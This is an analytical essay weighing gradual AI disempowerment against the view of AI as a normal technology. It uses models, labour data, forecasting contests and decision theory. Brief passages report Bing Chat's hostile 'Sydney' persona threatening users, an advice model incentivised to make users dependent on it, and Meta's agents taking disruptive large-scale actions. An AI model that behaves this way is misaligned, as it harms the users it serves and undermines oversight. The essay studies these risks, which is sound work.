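The weakest premise is that firms grow faster by giving up control and not merely by using AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall far behind, but competition could strongly favour using AI and only weakly favour removing people from final decisions. Suppose that firms that delegate everything to AI grow 20 per cent faster than firms that don't use it, and that firms that use AI but keep a person in charge of final decisions grow 18 per cent faster. The firms that delegate everything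 would need about 25 periods to go from 1 per cent to half of a market shared with firms that don't use AI, but about 270 periods if they shared it with the overseen firms.

Some of AI's advantage over human workers may also come from the law. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers must pay social security contributions and meet minimum wage and safety standards for people, while AI has few equivalent costs. A legislature could narrow that gap without banning anything, much as regulators ended the old safety races by changing competitors' incentives.

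*Who's in Charge?* adds an earlier stage to the process. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with people who work with AI. If these human-AI teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it. This stage makes the argument more plausible for the near future, but the paper presents it only as a possibility.

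Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. All three conditions seem to hold, because the personality differed from the usual one, spread through copying, and attracted attention that helped it spread. It did little harm, though, and people noticed and disliked it, so AI companies now usually select against it by adjusting their public models to suppress it.

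### Backlash, and competition between states

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks that gradual scenarios leave out negative feedback, such as conflict, backlash and collective action, which could slow or reverse the process they describe. Jedlička's August 2026 paper examines the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that they include only positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next one worse.

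Jedlička expects organised resistance because earlier technologies provoked it. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Workers displaced by AI may be better at organising than the Luddites were, because many will be highly skilled professionals. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, facing a movement of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Fear of advanced AI could start such a conflict before the technology arrives.

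A forecast that leaves out reversals will predict a complete takeover from almost any advantage. In the market example, if delegating firms still grow 5 per cent faster but 2 per cent of their business returns to human control each period because customers complain, courts intervene or workers strike, delegation levels off at about 58 per cent of the market. If 5 per cent returns each period, delegation dies out, even though it is still the more profitable practice.

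The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss how states, markets and cultures restrain one another, and argue that this restraint may fail. They also consider revolt, and expect that an AI-powered security service could predict unrest and stop it early. But Jedlička is right that they say little about who would resist and what might make resistance succeed.

The historical cases are better evidence that people will resist than that they will win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers could strike because studios still needed their scripts, which suggests that resistance works best while employers depend on people. Jedlička also accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before any revolt interrupted it.

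The main structural reply is that states and cultures face competition too. Voters may force their government to keep people in charge of companies and ministries, but Kulveit and colleagues expect a country that does so to lose ground to rivals that don't, especially in military affairs, economic planning and diplomacy. Jedlička argues that Europe, China and the United States will adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, but a structural theorist would see those differences as the variation on which selection acts.

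This reply is weaker for states than for firms. Firms often go bankrupt, whereas rich countries hardly ever disappear, and there are fewer than 200 countries for selection to act on. If keeping people in charge lowered a country's growth by 1 percentage point a year, a rival that started at the same size would take about 70 years to become twice as large. Many countries live safely beside neighbours much more than twice their size. The reply is strongest for armies, because a country that falls behind militarily may not get the chance to catch up.

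Competition between states has sometimes helped ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Competition gave states reason to educate people and extend their rights. The worry is that the same competition would reward the opposite once machines could do the work and the fighting. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on the contested premise that states protected their citizens mainly because they needed them, rather than because of law or conviction.

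### Models of growing dependence

In the market example, the outcome depended on how often people took decisions back. A few researchers have tried to model why people might stop doing so.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers one person and an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

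ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message encourages reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, reliance climbs until the person follows the advice about two-thirds of the time. Oberman compares this to a driver who stops checking the directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone.

An AI adviser rewarded for the user's approval may benefit from making the user reliant on it, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A developer who tested only short sessions would see nothing wrong. Clearing the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive, though it doesn't restore what the user has already lost. Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to form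 a better plan of their own, and it covers one person rather than a society.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of human skill to AI by analogy with a bacterium living inside a host, which can lose most of its genes because the host does the work those genes did. The paper cites a finding that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks detected 21 per cent fewer precancerous growths once it was taken away. In the model, human capability holds up until AI reaches about 0.85 on a scale of capability, and then collapses. Doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves most human capability. The threshold is a useful idea, and a hospital or ministry could try the remedy cheaply. But the 0.85 figure comes from the chosen equations, so officials could not use it to tell how close a real ministry was to collapse.

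Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process among people who haven't yet lost any work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the skills it requires, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. This is a reason to doubt that the rate of reversal would stay constant, as it does in the market example.

Sienicki and Sienicki would rate human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but they treat a low score as describing only the present, because people might still be able to restore their influence. A single score would also hide how influence was divided among people, so a society in which a thousand people controlled all the AI systems might score fairly well.

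### What researchers could measure now

Researchers can estimate part of the elasticity from prices and spending. If AI gets cheaper and firms' spending on it rises relative to their wage bills, the elasticity is above 1 for the work that AI currently does. If that spending falls relative to wages, the elasticity is below 1. Researchers would have to separate this price effect from the effect of AI learning new tasks, which also raises spending. They could also record which essential tasks still need people and how long each continues to need them, although a task that has not been automated in ten years may still be automated in the next ten.

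Researchers could also measure the growth advantage from delegation by comparing similar branches of the same company, with human approval removed in some of them at random. The branches that keep human approval should also use AI, because the selection argument needs an advantage from giving up control. Simply comparing firms would be misleading, because well-run firms may adopt AI early and would have grown faster anyway.

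The rate of reversal is one of the most important quantities in the argument, and organisations could report it without much trouble. They would need to record when they took people out of a decision, whether they ever put them back, and how much it cost to do so. If reversals became rarer and more expensive each year while complaints stayed the same, Jedlička's negative feedback would be weakening.

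## Whether the harm would be seen in time, and what has been measured

Until organisations record which decisions they take back from AI, both sides have to argue from existing figures, which mostly cover jobs, chatbot conversations and the abilities of new models. An observation supports one view over another only if it is more likely when that view is true, and most of the evidence so far is weak by that standard.

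### Calm years and bad years

Suppose that if AI is a normal technology, employment data have a 90 per cent chance of showing low unemployment and steady hiring in any given year. In the early stage of gradual disempowerment, when people still have plenty of work, the chance might be 80 per cent. After one such year, someone who began with even odds between the two views would multiply them by 0.9/0.8, which gives 9 to 8 in favour of normal technology, or about 53 per cent against 47.

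This person would learn more from a bad year. On the same assumptions, a bad year has a 10 per cent chance on the normal view and a 20 per cent chance in early disempowerment, so it would move even odds to 67 against 33 in favour of disempowerment. Five good years would move even odds to only about 64 against 36 in favour of the normal view, if each counted as separate evidence. In practice they would move the odds less, because good years tend to follow good years whatever AI is doing.

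If disempowerment were further along, the chance of a calm year might be only 30 per cent. One calm year would then raise the probability of the normal view from 50 to 75 per cent. Employment data would therefore become a good test only once people would probably have lost much of their work already.

These probabilities are invented, and the two sides would choose different ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes out about how fast people are adopting AI. That can happen even if nobody reasons badly. If one person thinks casual chatbot use usually leads to deeper dependence and another thinks it usually stays casual, the same survey can increase their disagreement.

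### From the first sign to a law

Evidence also has to arrive early enough for somebody to use it. Suppose a ministry's staff can reliably overrule 90 per cent of its AI systems' decisions, and this share falls by 3 percentage points a year. A yearly survey has a margin of error of 5 points, so the difference between two surveys has a margin of about 7, and the decline isn't clear until the third year. Researchers then take a year to publish and two more to establish the cause, and the legislature takes three to pass a law and put it into effect. By then nine years have passed and the share has fallen to 63 per cent.

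If the share of decisions that staff could overrule fell by 10 points a year, the next survey would reveal it and the law would take effect after seven years. By then, staff could overrule only 20 per cent of the decisions. The faster decline is easier to detect but does much more damage, because detection is only a small part of the delay.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread, a government that notices the harm late may still have time to respond. In their Knight Institute essay, they acknowledge that people might instead adopt AI so quickly that regulators can't intervene "until it is too late". They had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks when they wrote the essay in 2025, but they call slow regulation a problem even if adoption never speeds up.

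Establishing the cause may take longest. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it has with social media, where regulators were slow to act. Norms also take time to develop. Transport regulators have had more than a century to develop standards, and in the early decades of the car people didn't think manufacturers were responsible for safety.

The concession about social media matters for the standard of proof, because a government that won't restrict anything until researchers have shown that AI caused a diffuse harm may wait as long as governments have waited with social media. In the ministry's case, each extra year of waiting does some harm.

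### What companies disclose and researchers study

Published evidence about AI isn't a random sample of what AI does. Casper and colleagues argue that several biases, including companies' choices about what to reveal, make some harms much less visible than others. When Bing Chat threatened its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it.

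Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can train a language model not to make openly hateful statements about a group of people and check fairly easily whether the training worked. The same model may still associate that group with different words and ideas in ways that are harder to spot. Casper and colleagues also cite a review of tests meant to show whether AI systems are harmless, which found that many of the tests reflected how capable a system was in general.

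Harm without a precedent is even harder to find in past data. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine flights 39 per cent of the time, so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

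Industry money may influence which questions researchers ask. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. According to another study that Casper and colleagues cite, a large majority of computer science faculty have worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

These biases are good reasons not to take comfort from a lack of published evidence, especially if only the company could have published it, but we can't use them to work out how much harm is hidden. Microsoft might have kept quiet about an alarming discovery or about a trivial and embarrassing mistake. Some pressures also work the other way, since an AI company may gain from making its product sound powerful, and a researcher who has spent years warning about AI may be quick to see harm.

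### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The most direct measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The study looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

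Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which isn't disempowering in itself but may make other harm more likely. The risks were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health. Some users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and appeared to send them word for word.

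A low rate can still affect many people. The paper reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, and one in 1,000 carried a severe risk, that would be 800,000 severe-risk conversations. However, nobody has shown that the rate for Claude applies to ChatGPT. The researchers also measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In a few transcripts that did, some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back regretting it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

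Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. That trend comes from a different sample, conversations that users chose to give feedback on, so it may only reflect a change in who gives feedback. The researchers say they don't know the cause.

For privacy reasons, the researchers also rated each conversation separately. Someone who asks for a little advice every day, and after a year can no longer decide anything alone, might look fine in every transcript. The study could therefore miss the slow growth of reliance that Oberman modelled.

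Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in finding little harm. The other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and might be inclined to find more. This mix gives some protection against bias, but outsiders would need Anthropic's data to repeat the analysis.

The rates themselves are little help in deciding between the two views, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that chatbots have had harmful effects that surprised most observers, including what people call "AI psychosis". The users' ratings are harder to reconcile with their view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control mostly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That mechanism depends on customers being dissatisfied, but users gave a thumbs-up to the conversations with moderate or severe risks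 more often than to conversations in general.

Still, people sometimes want to defer, and *Who's in Charge?* doesn't treat deference as disempowering unless it distorts people's beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their own values. A thumbs-up also records how someone felt at the time. Asking the same users again six months later would better test whether the market can correct the problem.

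### Jobs that employers never filled

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US published an estimate that the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than past growth implied. They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and compared it with actual employment of about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

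White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing workers, so the change appeared in hiring data but not in the unemployment rate.

The institute subtitled its report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", but its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on the trend line. There would be no gap if factors unrelated to AI had slowed white-collar employment growth after 2019 to about two-thirds of a percentage point a year below that trend.

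The researchers also compared industries that use AI widely with the whole economy, which deals with some of this. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in those industries was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. Interest rates rose for everybody, so they can't easily explain the difference unless the industries that use AI most are also unusually sensitive to them. Those industries may also have hired the most people during the pandemic, which could explain some of the difference. A stronger study would compare junior staff whose jobs AI can largely do with junior staff at the same companies whose jobs it can't.

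Similarly, a Stanford study reported in August found entry-level employment down 19 per cent in fields affected by AI, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). However, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found in November 2025 that young college graduates had lost much of their advantage over people who only finished high school. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates was the smallest since the late 1970s. According to a summary by All4Ed (2026), an American education group, the main reason was a decades-long decline in how readily graduates find work, which began before the pandemic and before modern AI.

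The Cleveland study doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because AI could have made an old decline steeper and the study came out a year before the missing-jobs report. But it means that a poor job market for graduates isn't in itself a sign of AI. Standard statistics may also mislead in the other direction. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* points out that they can fail to fully capture the jobs that new technologies create.

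Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall, the figure would do little to settle the dispute, because both sides expect job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor list heavy losses in particular occupations among the harms they expect from a normal technology, and say their expectations for labour are towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. Structural theorists may expect the losses to come later.

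The shortfall in hiring beginners is better evidence about whether a slow harm would be noticed, because it built up over several years and anyone who followed only unemployment or layoffs could have missed it. It is also something specific for governments to watch, because companies that hire few beginners now will in ten years have fewer experienced people, who would have to check an AI system's work or take that work back.

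### The forecasting contests

Predictions made in advance are harder to reinterpret afterwards, and Narayanan and Kapoor made an unusually concrete one in their Knight Institute essay. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple automated tools. In their view, forecasting differs from chess because much of the error comes from chance and skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

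They admitted that making the prediction precise required some care. For instance, they weren't sure how much to allow for poor calibration, as when someone gives a 90 per cent probability to things that happen only 80 per cent of the time.

Metaculus has run a series of contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores for each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

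| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to show that they were better than the bots. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four individual professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

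The contest is also too small to detect a modest advantage on either side. The margin of error in the spring was about 3.6 points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions. The questions also covered every subject on the site, from elections and geopolitics to Tesla's deliveries, so the result for geopolitics alone might be different.

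Other comparisons give similar results, though there is some dispute. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that AI hadn't equalled superforecasters in its own client work, though it admitted that the sample was small. Good Judgment also has an interest in the answer, because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

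Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price. *The copier line* found that on these questions, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a system could have outscored most of the field just by copying the price.

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The forecasting contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a change of mind after a year in which AI went from uncompetitive to close to the best human forecasters, though de Neufville also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

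So far the prediction has held, since matching trained people isn't the same as meaningfully outperforming them, but it now looks much more likely to fail than it did in mid-2025. If skilled people are close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the bots should now stop improving relative to them. They will have been wrong about where the limit lies if the bots pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons.

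Gradual disempowerment may only require AI to match people at forecasting, though. A bank could replace its analysts with a cheaper AI that forecasts about as well. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, people could still lose that work and the influence that came with it.

### Mathematics and self-improvement

In the Asterisk statement of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors said they expected that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently. That expectation proved wrong within about a year, at least in mathematics. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean,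 a language in which a computer can check every step.

Someone could object that mathematics isn't science, or that a discovery isn't independent if people chose the problem. The first objection has some force, because nobody needs a laboratory, a group of patients or a safety permit to prove a theorem, and a computer can check the proof.

That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of where AI advances quickly. Their Knight Institute essay points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours by playing against itself, while a similar process for self-driving cars on real roads took more than two decades. They expect slow progress in fields where researchers have to experiment on people or organisations, such as drug testing and economic policy. The mathematical results of late 2026 therefore show that they underestimated what the models could do, but do little to weaken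 their argument about bottlenecks outside the technology.

The mistake doesn't clearly favour the other camp either, because all five signed the statement, although the *AI 2027* signatories said they agreed with this part of it "only barely".

Recursive self-improvement is a more serious test of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because they named it themselves. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They also said in the piece that the AI community was nowhere close to it.

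In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

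"Nowhere close" is hard to defend after that. But AI that helps people do research faster is still some way from AI that improves itself without them, and METR's estimate doesn't show that each improvement will make the next one come sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that automation would play a gradually growing part in AI development, which is compatible with a doubling. Since they never specified how much self-improvement would count against their view, both they and their critics can cite the result as support.

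Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the disclosure is still selective, and it affects one of the few measurements that both camps consider important. METR also found that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration.

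Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing that November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models. The company with the best access to the data therefore applied a standard that doesn't require waiting for evidence from current models.

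### Capability and impact

Narayanan and Kapoor's general reply to news of this kind is that capability is not the same as impact. They say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, nor should a disappointing model make anyone more sympathetic to it.

A forecast by one of their opponents gives this some support. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections on a large scale, which hadn't happened by September 2025, and few foresaw the effects of AI companions.

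Structural theorists have made fewer predictions that can be checked, because *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a direction of change without giving dates. But if informed people are this bad at predicting social effects, the indicators anyone chooses today, including theirs, may be the wrong ones.

The reply also creates a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. If only impact counts, and impact takes decades, evidence that they are wrong will come late too. They would be asking other people to wait years for their view to be tested.

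They do accept some earlier tests. In the Asterisk statement, they say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. By strong AGI they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also want to measure how intensively people use AI, whether it assists workers or replaces them, and how consequential the tasks are. They are turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They say their claims about barriers outside the technology will face a much harder test once AI agents have those abilities.

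Medicine offers an example of how impact might be observed. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 11 per cent of doctors said in 2023 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and 12 per cent said so in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow and sensible adoption. A jump to 60 per cent within three years would count against their timetable. But it would give structural theorists little support if doctors still made the final decision and could easily stop using the chatbot.

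We would learn more about both views from what happens after AI fails or people object. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Ars Technica reported in August 2026 that Meta had abandoned a plan to become "AI-native". The plan had included cutting some teams by 60 per cent, and the company's agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". This is the kind of correction that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from the market. But Meta is only one company, and it gave up on agents that made damaging mistakes, so we can't infer from this case whether companies would also take back decisions from agents that worked well.

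Suppose somebody studied 100 organisations that had handed important decisions to reliable AI and then faced complaints from the people affected. Suppose also that the chance of most of them restoring human control was 60 per cent under the normal view and 20 per cent under the structural view. Finding that most had done so would move even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of the normal view. Nine calm years of employment data would shift the odds by about as much.

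## How irreversibility changes the amount of evidence needed

Odds of 3 to 1 would justify some AI policies and not others, because the evidence a government needs depends on how much harm it would do by being wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people, but they can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

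Let F be the harm of acting on a false claim, and M the harm of failing to act on a true one. Acting does less harm on average than not acting if the probability that the claim is true is above F/(F + M). If the jurors in the accountant's trial think F is ten times M, they should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In the company's lawsuit, where F and M are about equal, the threshold is about 50 per cent.

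Statistical conventions involve the same kind of judgement. Researchers often accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but Rudner quotes a textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. At the 5 per cent level, the ministry that surveyed its staff every year needed three years to conclude that they were losing the ability to overrule its AI. If officials accepted a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, a fall of just under 6 points would be enough, instead of about 7, and they could reach the same conclusion after two years.

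Some of Rudner's opponents said that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Philosophers still dispute this answer, but a government can't just report a probability, because it has to either restrict AI or leave it alone. Two officials can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is sufficient.

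### The value of waiting to learn

A government can also wait and find out more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when one choice can't be undone, keeping the other choices open has value. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farmland.

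Suppose the owner would earn 100 from farming by clearing the forest now, or 80 by clearing it in ten years. By then, researchers will know whether the forest's plants are worth 160 or 20, which are equally likely. Clearing the forest now is better than committing to keep it, which is worth 90 on average. But waiting is worth 120 on average, because the owner can keep the forest if its plants are worth 160, or clear it and earn 80 if they are worth 20.

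Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If A and B are the later values of keeping the forest and of clearing it, and E is an average over what might happen, then

value of learning = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here that is 120 − 90, or 30. It is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the new information. Keeping the forest without learning anything would leave the owner 10 worse off than clearing it now, so the net gain from waiting is 30 − 10, or 20.

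The argument for waiting doesn't hold if the owner won't learn anything, or if a cleared forest would quickly grow back as it was. Most real cases lie in between. The OECD points out that a second forest might look just like the first but have different ecological features.

### Collingridge's dilemma

An owner who leaves a forest alone can still decide later whether to log it. A government that waits before restricting AI, however, may lose some of its choices because companies and ministries keep adopting the technology in the meantime.

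David Collingridge argued in 1980 that early in a technology's life, people could control it fairly easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because new technologies are still changing, and people see their effects only after deploying them widely and building them into social and economic life.

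Collingridge gave several reasons why controlling a technology becomes expensive. A technology becomes entrenched when other systems come to depend on it. Competing firms and countries may put all their effort into improving it and stop looking for alternatives. Large, capital-intensive projects take years to change. All of this could happen with AI, but Collingridge claimed only that late control is expensive and slow. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about permanent loss requires the stronger claim that late control is impossible.

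If people learn about harm mainly by using a technology, a government that delays adoption also delays the evidence. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, so that harms come to light sooner and regulators can respond. However, Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds that the argument depends partly on whether people can "un-deploy" AI or fix its faults later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual if society can learn about the risks over time. Learning by use is therefore a good reason to let one bank, but not every bank at once, try out an AI loan officer.

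### A worked example

Let p be the probability that a slow harm from AI is real. A government can prevent the harm now at a cost of 6, in whatever units it uses for money, lost benefits and suffering. If it waits until the harm is visible, it pays nothing if the harm was never real. If the harm is real, the total cost is 16 if people can still reverse it and 100 if they can't. Let q be the chance that they can't. The average cost of waiting is then

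p × [16(1 − q) + 100q] = p(16 + 84q)

At a p of 10 per cent, waiting costs 1.6 if the harm is certainly reversible (q = 0) and 10 if it is certainly irreversible (q = 1). Acting now is cheaper than waiting once q exceeds about 52 per cent. If q is 0, the government should act now only if p is above 37.5 per cent, but if q is 1, a p of just over 6 per cent is enough. Irreversibility can therefore make much weaker evidence sufficient, even though it doesn't make the harm more likely.

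The government could also pay for research. At a p of 10 per cent and a q of 50 per cent, acting now costs 6 and waiting costs 5.8. Suppose a study costs 1 and reliably shows whether the harm is real in time to prevent it. The average cost, including the study, would fall to 1.6, because the government would pay the 6 only one time in ten. The study would be worth paying for even if it had only a one-in-five chance of giving an answer. It would be worthless if the answer always came too late, which is a risk for questions about how states will treat people they no longer need.

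The example assumes that early action always works. If it prevented the harm only half the time, the required probabilities would double, to 75 per cent when q is 0 and 12 per cent when q is 1. This assumption matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect many of their proposed limits to be stopgaps.

### When the restriction is hard to undo

Early restrictions can also become permanent. If there is a one-in-four chance of this, and a permanent restriction causes a total loss of 30 instead of 6, acting now causes an average loss of 12. When p is 10 per cent, the loss from waiting is at most 10, so it is smaller whatever q is.

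| Chance that the harm is irreversible (q) | Average cost of waiting if the harm is real | Act now if p is above: restriction always temporary | Act now if p is above: one-in-four chance it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25% | 37 | 16% | 32% |
| 50% | 58 | 10% | 21% |
| 100% | 100 | 6% | 12% |

Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to act or a reason to wait. People who agree about p can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about q and about policy lock-in, the chance that a restriction becomes permanent. If both sides put p at 20 per cent, a structural theorist who thinks that q is 75 per cent and lock-in 5 per cent would calculate an expected loss of 7.2 from acting and 15.8 from waiting. A normal-technology author who thinks that q is 5 per cent and lock-in 25 per cent would calculate an expected loss of 12 from acting and about 4 from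 waiting. These numbers are invented, but they fit the fears each side describes.

Environmental economists have studied this problem for decades. Pindyck (2006) explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that a government that lets a long-lasting pollutant build up will regret it if the damage turns out to be worse than expected. If the damage turns out to be milder, the government will instead regret having made companies install expensive, long-lived equipment. These two kinds of irreversibility matter only when the future is uncertain and someone might later want to reverse the decision.

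Several of the climate models that Pindyck reviews favour a slow start. In one, only the irreversibility of spending mattered, because temperatures rose slowly enough for later governments to make up for the delay by cutting emissions a little more. Models that include a possible catastrophe can favour earlier and stricter action, but Pindyck notes that the modellers more or less assumed the catastrophe rather than inferring it from evidence. An economist who modelled gradual disempowerment today would also have to assume the catastrophe.

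One of these models implies that if a catastrophe is equally likely however much people pollute, they should pollute more, since restraint means giving something up and doesn't protect them. This is awkward for structural theorists, because if humans will lose influence through competition between countries whatever any one government does, that government likewise gains little by restricting AI. To justify acting early, structural theorists have to show both that the danger is great and that policy can reduce it.

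Restrictions can become permanent in ordinary ways. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their Knight Institute essay that regulation tends to fix categories too early. A law might class all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, although an insurer may use it to read scanned forms as well as to decide claims. Companies would then organise themselves around the category, even if it later made little sense. The economist Sims says that sunk costs and political inflexibility are irreversibilities that favour less strict environmental policy, and that this effect is often larger than the effect of irreversible damage.

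The prospect of a rule can do harm before the rule exists. Gans (2024), an earlier draft of the adoption paper, cites research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible. If a useful implant is delayed as a result, nobody can later recover the years without it.

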